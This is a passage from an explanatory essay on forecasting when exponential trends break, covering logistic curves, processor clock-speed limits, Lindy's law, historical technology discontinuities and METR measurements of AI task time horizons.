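| Internet users | Ceilings of 72% of people in the US, about 67% in the EU and 33% elsewhere | Over 90% in the US and EU and about two-thirds elsewhere by 2024 |
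| US economic output | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.4% a year in 2012–2024, up from 1.8% in 2000–2012 |
| Windows operating systems | Windows XP remains the longest-lived version | Windows 10 lasted almost a year longer |
| Milestones in the history of the universe | Next one around 2033 | Not yet known |

Modis's AIDS forecast was impressive because he fitted the curve to data up to 1988, when others feared a catastrophe, and later figures followed it closely until better drugs brought deaths down. The chip comparison is inexact, since the 2012 figure is for an Intel server processor and the 2023 one is for an Apple chip that includes a graphics processor, but the increase is nearly four times the maximum he allowed.

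Modis expected a second wave of internet growth in poorer countries, after about a decade of slow growth. This slowdown never came, and the number of users worldwide roughly doubled between 2005 and 2010. Allowing for further waves makes his general rule hard to test, because if a quantity passes its predicted ceiling, he can treat the first S-curve as complete and start another.

His milestone forecast has the same difficulty. Modis (2020) points out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential fit to his milestones would have predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he says that none occurred. But people have to judge what counts as a milestone on the scale of agriculture or the steam engine, and he suggests that AI may be part of the next one. In 2012 Modis acknowledged that the acceleration might only seem real because people remember recent events better.

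### Two ceilings that fit the same data

Suppose a technology's level is 1 at the start and 7 after 20 years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 passes through both points if its growth rate $r$ is 10.0 percent a year, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 does so if $r$ is 9.8 percent.

| Year | Level with a ceiling of 100 | Level with a ceiling of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
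| 5 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.68 | 2.65 | 1% |
| 15 | 4.36 | 4.31 | 1% |
| 20 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0% |
| 30 | 17.0 | 18.4 | 8% |
| 40 | 35.9 | 47.3 | 32% |
| 46 | 50.6 | 81.9 | 62% |
| 60 | 80.7 | 259 | 221% |
| 100 | 99.6 | 945 | 850% |

During the first 20 years, the curves are never much more than 1 percent apart. A small difference in growth rate offsets the tenfold difference in ceiling, so measurements with errors of a few percent could not distinguish the curves. The gap reaches 8 percent in year 30, when the lower curve is still 16 years from its inflection point. The two ceilings are easy to tell apart by year 46, but by then the lower curve has reached its inflection point and its growth has begun to slow.

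Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem can be worse than this. They replace the bracket in the logistic equation with a general damping function $H(A)$, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic case, $H$ starts falling immediately, so perfect measurements would reveal the ceiling. But $H$ could instead stay at exactly 1 until the technology is halfway to its ceiling:

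$$H(A)=\min\left(1,\;2-\frac{2A}{K}\right)$$

Growth is then perfectly exponential up to $K/2$, so measurements taken before that point contain no information about $K$, even if they are infinitely many and free of error. Similarly, when a product spreads among enthusiasts first and ordinary buyers later, the enthusiasts' purchases may give little indication of how many others will want it.

A logistic curve fitted to data from before the inflection point tends to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, which places the inflection point near the present. Forecasters have often predicted a plateau too early for this reason. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is already strong at low levels, in which case it is an upper bound. Independent knowledge about the ceiling helps more than a better fit.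 In an epidemic, for instance, the number of people infected cannot exceed the population.

Modis's own work shows how much the choice of data matters. His logistic fit to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion. When he fitted the years 0 to 2000 instead, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached around the year 2700. (He also writes that this curve had reached 23 percent of its ceiling, which would put the ceiling at about 26 billion.)

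### How successive S-curves form an exponential

A long exponential trend can continue after the technology behind it has flattened if another takes over. Suppose that each new technology multiplies performance by $M$ as it matures, and that a new one arrives every $T$ years. In the long run, performance grows at the rate

$$g=\frac{\ln M}{T}$$

If each technology brings a tenfold improvement and a new one arrives every ten years, performance grows by 23 percent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles every three years. On a logarithmic plot the trend looks like a staircase with a constant average slope. If the S-curves overlap enough, the steps blur into a straight line.

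Growth slows if either condition fails. If technologies arrive every 20 years instead of every 10, the growth rate halves. If each one brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, growth slows even if they arrive on time. When inventors stop finding new technologies, the trend continues until the latest one has matured, so it may look unbroken for years after the last invention.

Kurzweil accepts that every technology saturates but expects new ones to keep taking over indefinitely. Modis replies that the succession itself follows a larger S-curve. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three. Both totals are obviously limited, by the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. It is less clear that the number of ways to compute is limited.

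### A theorem on staggered S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove what happens if the number of technologies is fixed. They use the result to argue that AI progress could soon slow. In their model, overall capability is the product of $k$ logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and with inflection points evenly spaced at a distance $\alpha$ of at least 2:

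$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(x-i\alpha),\qquad\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ is time, in units that give each technology an initial growth rate of 1. The theorem divides the curve into three stages:

- Up to $x=0$, before any technology has reached its inflection point, capability grows exponentially, as $e^{kx}$.
- Between the first and last inflection points, capability is roughly $\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$.
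- After the last inflection point, capability stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The proof works by finding upper and lower bounds for the product, but the growth rate shows the reason more directly. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and each logistic factor grows at the rate $1-\sigma$, the fraction of its ceiling that remains. So

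$$\frac{1}{f}\frac{df}{dx}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\big)$$

Every term falls over time, so the sum does too. Four technologies that each start out growing at 10 percent a year, with inflection points 40 years apart, together grow at 40 percent a year at first. The rate drops to about 30 percent after the first one flattens, then to 20, 10 and finally zero.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle stage as continuing exponential progress, but add that the base of the exponential shrinks. On a logarithmic plot, this stage bends downward throughout. A fixed set of technologies therefore cannot produce steady exponential growth once the first technology begins to flatten, so new ones have to keep arriving to sustain it.

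The model also has the odd feature that all $k$ technologies multiply capability from the beginning, including those that nobody has invented yet. When Ge and colleagues fit AI data, they use a more natural form, in which the second technology (training models to reason step by step) contributes nothing before it arrives. In that form, a new technology can raise the growth rate again, as in the staircase above. Neither version predicts whether another technology will arrive.

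### A century of airspeed records

The official airspeed record shows how a succession of technologies can end. The table lists selected records and the average growth since the row above.

| Year | Speed (mph) | Aircraft | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 26 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis, propeller | |
| 1939 | 469 | Messerschmitt Me 209, propeller | 9% |
| 1945 | 606 | Gloster Meteor, jet | 4% |
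| 1955 | 822 | F-100C Super Sabre, jet | 3% |
| 1965 | 2,070 | Lockheed YF-12A, jet | 10% |
| 1976 | 2,193 | Lockheed SR-71, jet | 0.5% |

The 1939 record stood for 30 years among piston-engined aircraft, but jets kept the overall record rising. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 raised it from 822 to 1,132 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that this gain would have taken 19 years at the earlier pace. It also finds that the record rose an average of 16 mph a year before the Delta 2 and 129 mph a year from then until 1965.

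This acceleration is eightfold only when measured in miles per hour. In percentage terms, growth rose from about 7 percent a year between 1906 and 1955 to about 10 percent a year over the next decade.

The SR-71's speed record has stood for 50 years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* counts three or four generations of technology in the series and attributes its end to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop the next. Faster flight was possible. The X-15 rocket plane reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph in 2004, though both had to be carried into the air by another aircraft. The official record stopped rising because few people had a reason to pay for a faster airplane that could take off by itself.

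By 1965, the record had just grown faster than in either of the two previous periods, and nothing in the data up to then showed that only one small improvement was left.

### Why processor clock speeds stopped rising

Clock-speed growth ended even more suddenly. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Clock speeds rose about 200-fold, or about 30 percent a year, from Intel's 80386 of 1985 to the Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, and then almost stopped rising.

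The increase relied on a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. A transistor's power use is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the switching frequency. If engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor $\kappa$, the capacitance also falls by $\kappa$ and the transistor can switch $\kappa$ times as fast. Its power use changes by

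$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\times\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\times\kappa=\frac{1}{\kappa^2}$$

The same area now holds $\kappa^2$ times as many transistors, so the power per unit of area stays the same. $\kappa$ was typically 1.4 per generation, so each generation could have twice as many transistors and a 40 percent faster clock without producing more heat.

The rule fails if the voltage stops falling.

| Change in one generation | Power per transistor | Power per unit of area |
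|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls, clock speeds up | halves | unchanged |
| Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | unchanged | doubles |
| Voltage fixed, clock fixed | falls by 30% | rises by 40% |

Voltage stopped falling at about 1 volt because of heat. A transistor blocks current by raising an energy barrier, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross it. A lower voltage needs a lower barrier, and at room temperature, lowering the barrier by 60 millivolts lets through at least ten times as much current. This limit depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't change it.

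Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed. According to *CPU DB*, an article about a Stanford database of 790 processors, they did this by splitting the handling of each instruction into more and shorter steps, from two in the 80386 to more than 30 in a late Pentium 4. Faster transistors alone would have raised clock speeds to only about 500 megahertz by 2012.

Between the two chips, dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell only about fourfold, and clock speed rose 200-fold. These changes should have raised power per unit of area by a factor of $16\times200/4^2=200$. Energy-saving designs kept the increase to about 32-fold, but by the mid-2000s the fastest processors were close to the limit of air cooling.

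Sources date the break differently. *CPU DB* reports that clock speeds stagnated from 2000, KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* puts the visible flattening of Intel's growth in 2003, and The Shape of Code dates the break to 2007. The National Research Council's data show single-processor performance growing by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterward.

Even so, the break was far sharper than in a logistic curve. At 30 percent a year, a logistic curve takes almost 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. If we take the ceiling as 4 gigahertz, Intel's processors covered that range in about six years, from 400 megahertz in 1998 to 3.6 gigahertz in 2004. The heat limit barely slowed designers until they reached it, much like a damping function that stays near 1 for most of the climb.

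Extrapolating from past clock speeds did not predict the break in their growth. Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* takes its points for 2001 to 2016 from a 2002 industry roadmap, drawn up before the break. The 2009 edition projected that the fastest clock rates would at most double each decade. People who studied the cause of the break predicted it better. KubeDojo notes that in 1999 the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar warned that faster clocks were pushing power density beyond what chips could handle. Intel canceled its next single-core processors in May 2004.

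### More transistors and parallel chips

Transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds stopped. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares two Intel processors released ten years apart.

| | Pentium 4 570J (2004) | Core i7-4790K (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.8 GHz | 4.0 GHz |
| Transistors | 125 million | 1.4 billion |
| Processor cores | 1 | 4 |
| Rated power | 115 W | 88 W |

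Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. This saves energy because a very fast core is inefficient. The National Research Council cites Intel data in which power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73, after adjusting for better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 would have been with the same transistor technology, but it used 23 times the power.

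By the same rule, a core that runs half as fast uses only 30 percent of the power. Two such cores can do the work of the original for 60 percent of its power if programmers can divide the work between them. Many older programs were a single sequence of steps, so they gained little from extra cores. Graphics and training AI models gained much more because they involve huge numbers of similar calculations.

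### The distance to the physical limits

The laws of physics limit computation itself, whatever technology carries it out. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

$$E=k_BT\ln2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules.

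Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, uses up to 700 watts to do about $10^{15}$ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, or $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per calculation. If each calculation erases about a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses around 240,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase them. That leaves room for 18 doublings of energy efficiency, or 45 years if efficiency doubles every two and a half years.

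A practical limit could come sooner. Heat can randomly flip a bit stored with too little energy, and keeping such errors below about one in $10^{17}$ takes roughly 40 times $k_BT$ per bit, almost 60 times Landauer's minimum. Only 12 doublings, or 30 years, would then remain. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built a competitive one.

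Limits on speed are much further away. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about $5\times10^{50}$ elementary operations a second, if all its mass became energy for computing. The H100 does about $10^{18}$ a second, if each 16-bit calculation counts as a thousand operations. Reaching Lloyd's limit from there would take about 109 doublings, or more than two centuries at one doubling every two years.

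These limits give only a latest possible date for the end of an exponential. If a quantity $A$ grows at a constant rate $g$ toward a limit $K$, that growth can last no longer than

$$t_{\max}=\frac{\ln(K/A)}{g}$$

Cost, demand or the limits of a particular material can end an exponential trend long before the technology reaches fundamental physical limits. Clock speeds stopped rising while they were still many orders of magnitude below those limits, because faster chips produced more heat than a fan could cheaply remove. To predict when a trend will break, a forecaster has to know which limit the technology will reach first and whether engineers will find a way around it.

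## Estimating when a trend will break without knowing the cause

Engineers who understood chip heating could foresee the end of rising clock speeds, but for many trends nobody knows which limit will come first. In a May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that critics of AI forecasts rely instead on the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", or S-curves. He accepts that this is technically true, but the slogan gives no date, so it can't show that a trend will flatten before it reaches any particular level.

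### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too soon. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would level off, but the rates kept falling. South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, but birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling. For years, forecasters also wrongly predicted that solar power installations were about to level off. The third example is an AI forecast, which the next section covers.

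Recent solar figures only partly support Alexander. The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That was 12 percent more than the year before. Total solar generation grew faster, by about 27 percent, to 2,800 terawatt-hours, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

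The International Energy Agency (IEA) has predicted another plateau. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected annual installations to dip slightly between 2026 and 2028, citing slowdowns in China and the United States. If annual installations stayed flat, total generation would keep rising, but linearly instead of exponentially.

Extrapolating the trend has also gone wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that solar power would reach 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its growth trend continued. In 2025 it supplied just over 8 percent of electricity, which is only part of energy use. Solar generation would have to grow by more than 50 percent a year to reach 20 percent of electricity alone by 2027. The IEA scenario that they compared with this trend had solar panels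 supplying 16 percent of electricity in 2050. One more doubling would nearly reach that, and generation last doubled in under three years.

Alexander chose his examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often early plateau forecasts are wrong. The chip industry made the opposite error in 2002, when it projected in its roadmap that clock speeds would keep rising.

### Lindy's law

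When nobody understands a trend, Alexander recommends assuming by default that it will last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the rule in 1982, after an anecdote about predicting how long comedians' careers would last.

The usual derivation assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Let $f$ be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the trend has lasted $T$ years, its total life is $T/f$. It will last at least $s$ more years if $T/f$ is at least $T+s$, which means that $f$ is at most $T/(T+s)$. The chance of that is

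$$P(\text{at least }s\text{ more years})=\frac{T}{T+s}$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so $T=7$. The chance of at least seven more years is $7/14$, or 50 percent. The chance of at least two more is $7/9$, which leaves a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years.

We can also use the rule to estimate the chance that a trend will reach a given level. Suppose a seven-year-old trend doubles every seven months. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 5.8 years, so the chance of reaching that level before the trend changes is $7/12.8$, or 55 percent.

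The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently derived the same formula. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he predicted that it would stand 2.66 to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he applied the same reasoning to the human species and estimated with 95 percent confidence that its total lifespan would be 0.2 million to 8 million years.

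A second derivation does not need a random moment. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, supposes that a thing has a constant chance $k$ per year of ending, but that we don't know $k$ and consider every value from 0 to some maximum $k_{\max}$ equally likely. Averaging the survival curve $e^{-kt}$ over those values gives

$$S(t)=\frac{1-e^{-k_{\max}t}}{k_{\max}t}\approx\frac{1}{k_{\max}t}$$

once $t$ is large. The chance of lasting $s$ more years after surviving $T$ is then $S(T+s)/S(T)$, which is again $T/(T+s)$. The trend does not become any sturdier with age. We only learn from its survival that $k$ is probably small.

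### Choices that change the answer

The formula gives a finite median but an infinite average, because very long survival is unlikely but still probable enough to raise the average without limit. For a seven-year-old trend, the first 100 future years contribute 19 years to the expected remaining life, the first 1,000 contribute 35, and the total keeps growing as more years are counted. Alexander's 22 percent is correct only if seven years is the median remaining life, although he writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years.

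Ord describes a family of such rules, in which a trend that has lasted $T$ years has a $(T/(T+s))^{\alpha}$ chance of lasting $s$ more. Different values of $\alpha$ correspond to different assumptions. The table applies three of these values to a seven-year-old trend.

| Assumption | α | Median years left | Average years left | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time left equals age | 2 | 2.9 | 7 | 40% |
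| Median time left equals age | 1 | 7 | infinite | 22% |
| Robustness drifts at random until it hits a minimum | 0.5 | 21 | infinite | 12% |

The starting date matters even more. Alexander uses the conventional date of 2019 but calls the choice somewhat arbitrary, and other dates are just as easy to defend.

| AI trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
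| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Founding of the field, 1956 | 70 years | 3% |

An "ending" here means any change in the trend's shape, including a switch to faster growth, so the 22 percent is not the chance of a plateau alone.

### Objections to the rule

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that Gott's derivation fails once we know the age of the thing in question. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but a particular twelve-year-old dog does not have an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves, a physicist, listed the 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten. Caves would win if the dog died before doubling its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so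 Caves would have won every bet.

Once we know something's age, its chance of surviving longer depends only on how long such things usually last. Caves shows that this gives Gott's formula only if we start with no idea of a typical lifespan, and concludes that the rule is reasonable only then. His objection does not refute Ord's derivation, because Ord starts from ignorance about the risk of ending rather than from the assumption that we are observing at a random moment.

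Gott has tested the rule on large samples, and *Space Longevity* reports that the 95 percent range was right for 94.55 percent of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. But Ord proves that the rule passes tests of this kind whatever the true distribution of lifespans. For example, people don't follow Lindy's law, but if we guess once a year that each person's remaining life equals their current age, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, so they will be well calibrated even though many are far off.

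*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* illustrates how rough these estimates are. Bathing machines, the wheeled huts in which swimmers changed, were in use for about 185 years. Doubling their age would have predicted their total lifespan to within 25 percent only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the time they were in use. The fraction is the same for any lifespan, because doubling the age is that accurate only between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the way through.

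People also usually ask about a trend once it has become conspicuous, which may be late in its life, rather than at a random moment.

Lindy's law fails most clearly when a trend is using up something we can measure. Suppose a trend needs twice as much of an input each year and already uses a sixteenth of the total supply, so the supply will last four more years. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 64 percent chance of lasting longer than that, but the trend can do so only if someone expands the supply or finds a substitute. The risk of ending rises steeply as the input runs out, and Ord shows that an exponentially growing risk removes the Lindy effect altogether. This is probably why human lifespans don't show the effect.

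Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than any default. He challenges people who say that AI will stop short of some dangerous level either to model the limits or to explain why they don't use Lindy's law. The demand is fair, but it also applies to optimists about growth. Under the same rule, a seven-year-old trend has only a 41 percent chance of lasting another ten years.

### Jumps in 38 technology trends

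Past technologies are another starting point. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess ratings.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

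| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the 14 largest robust jumps. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop transatlantic flight and the invention of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years.

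These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes gathering about ninety suggestions, partly from social media, a bounty for readers and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8 percent of technologies, compared with AI Impacts' 32 percent.

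A jump in the level is also different from a breakpoint in the growth rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

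Part of this overlap comes from the method. The researchers normally recognized a faster trend only at its third point, so the first points of a faster era could count as jumps.

The survey gives little evidence of how often progress stops, because it does not count a stall as a jump. The Egyptian pyramids produced one of the ten great jumps, in the height of the tallest structure. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, but the survey does not record that plateau.

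One case in the survey resembles a finite-time singularity. The size of the British navy's largest ships roughly followed a hyperbola with a critical time in the late 1860s. About a decade earlier, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. It lost money for years, and Grace writes that apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

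### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond measured how well extrapolation predicts the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they estimated the rate of change from the previous six years of data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is roughly proportional to

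$$\sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend. If the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the second is four times as large as the first.

The actual errors grew with time almost exactly as this formula predicts, although their squares were about twice as large as in its simplest version. A shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, and adjusting the formula for this made it match the errors. Solar panel prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, and the adjusted formula gives a central forecast of 37 percent of the starting price after ten years. It gives about a two-thirds chance that the price will be between 18 and 76 percent of the starting price.

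The data include several breaks in trend, so the measured forecast errors include their effect. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as we would expect if some trends were flattening.

This result somewhat overstates how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

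Knowing an industry's future production does not remove these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts that predicted cost from cumulative production, using actual future production figures. The errors were highly correlated with those of forecasts that used only past costs.

### How many years it takes to see a break

Statisticians usually test for a break by comparing the average growth rate before and after a suspected date and asking whether chance could explain the difference. The economist Gregory Chow published the classic version of this test in 1960. The tests for explosive share prices described earlier also look for a change in how a series grows.

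Suppose that a technology improves at an average rate $g$ a year, with yearly shocks of typical size $\sigma$, and the rate then halves. The average of $n$ new years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. By convention, a difference stands out from noise when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The difference here is $g/2$, so

$$\frac g2\ge\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\left(\frac{3.92\,\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

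The table applies this to Farmer and Lafond's figures, assuming we know the old rate exactly. The rates and shocks are changes in the logarithm of cost.

| Technology | Yearly improvement | Typical shock | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4 | 7 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 5 | 10 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 11 | 22 |
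| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 15 | 31 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 35 | 71 |

For transistors, four new yearly figures give an even chance of noticing that progress has halved. For solar panels it takes 35 figures, and by then the panels would cost nearly six times as much as the old trend predicts.

In practice we also have to estimate the old rate. With 33 years of earlier data on solar panels, that estimate is so uncertain that we would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the change, even with unlimited new data.

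More frequent measurements do not help if the shocks accumulate, because twelve monthly figures contain the same total movement as one yearly figure. If the noise were only measurement error around a known, steady line, a halved rate in the solar figures would stand out after about five years instead of 35, and monthly data would shorten the wait. Farmer and Lafond found that accumulating shocks described technology costs better than measurement error around a steady line did.

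These figures apply only if we already know when the break might have happened. If we search the whole record for the most likely break date, some date will look unusual by chance. A common version of the test therefore raises the threshold from about two standard errors to about three, which more than doubles the years required. It also excludes possible breaks in roughly the last 15 percent of the record, because too few points follow them.

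This delay also makes Lindy's law less reliable, because the rule depends on the time since the last change. A trend that looks seven years old may have changed two years ago without anyone being able to tell. The chance of another change within two years would then be 50 percent instead of 22 percent.

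## Whether AI progress shows a break

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of leading AI models on software tasks doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growth may have switched to a faster rate at a breakpoint, or it may be accelerating continuously. New test tasks may also explain part of the change.

### How METR measures a time horizon

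METR tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve for the chance $p$ that the model completes a task of length $t$:

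$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b\log_2t$$

The time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is $2^{a/b}$. The constant $b$ describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures give a $b$ of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43 percent. GPT-5 would succeed about 36 percent of the time on tasks that take a person four and a half hours.

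A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI agent can do what someone who knows the project does in a day.

### How changed tasks moved the trend

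In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times before and after the change.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
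| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row is the same in both columns partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and reused their old scores. For later models, the revised tasks made growth look about 20 percent faster because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

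However, even on the old tasks alone, the doubling time was much shorter for models released since 2024 than for the whole period, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration.

By the spring of 2026 the best models were also nearing the limit of what the revised test could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks took longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a test has so few harder tasks left, scores can level off even if models keep improving.

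METR therefore built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They also found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

Horizons measured on different sets of tasks do not match. If growth was tenfold over the year before the November report, the best public model of late 2025 should have had a horizon of about 2.7 hours, but METR had measured 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 on the earlier tasks. Plotting that measurement and the November report's horizon on one chart gives a doubling time of five months for that year, an apparent slowdown that may come only from the harder test.

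The change also affects how accurate forecasts look. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that was much too low and expected more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, but both guesses were about the older kind of task.

### A switch to a faster rate or a continuing acceleration

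The doubling time falls with both an upward breakpoint and hyperbolic growth. After a breakpoint it stays at its new value, while in hyperbolic growth it keeps falling linearly until it reaches zero at the critical time.

We can compare the two by calculating doubling times from three models that METR tested on both the old and the revised tasks.

| Interval | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
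| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 211 days | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |

Growth was faster in the second interval on both sets of tasks. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is almost the same as the figure for the second interval. This pattern looks more like a switch from one exponential to a faster one around the start of 2025 than like a hyperbola.

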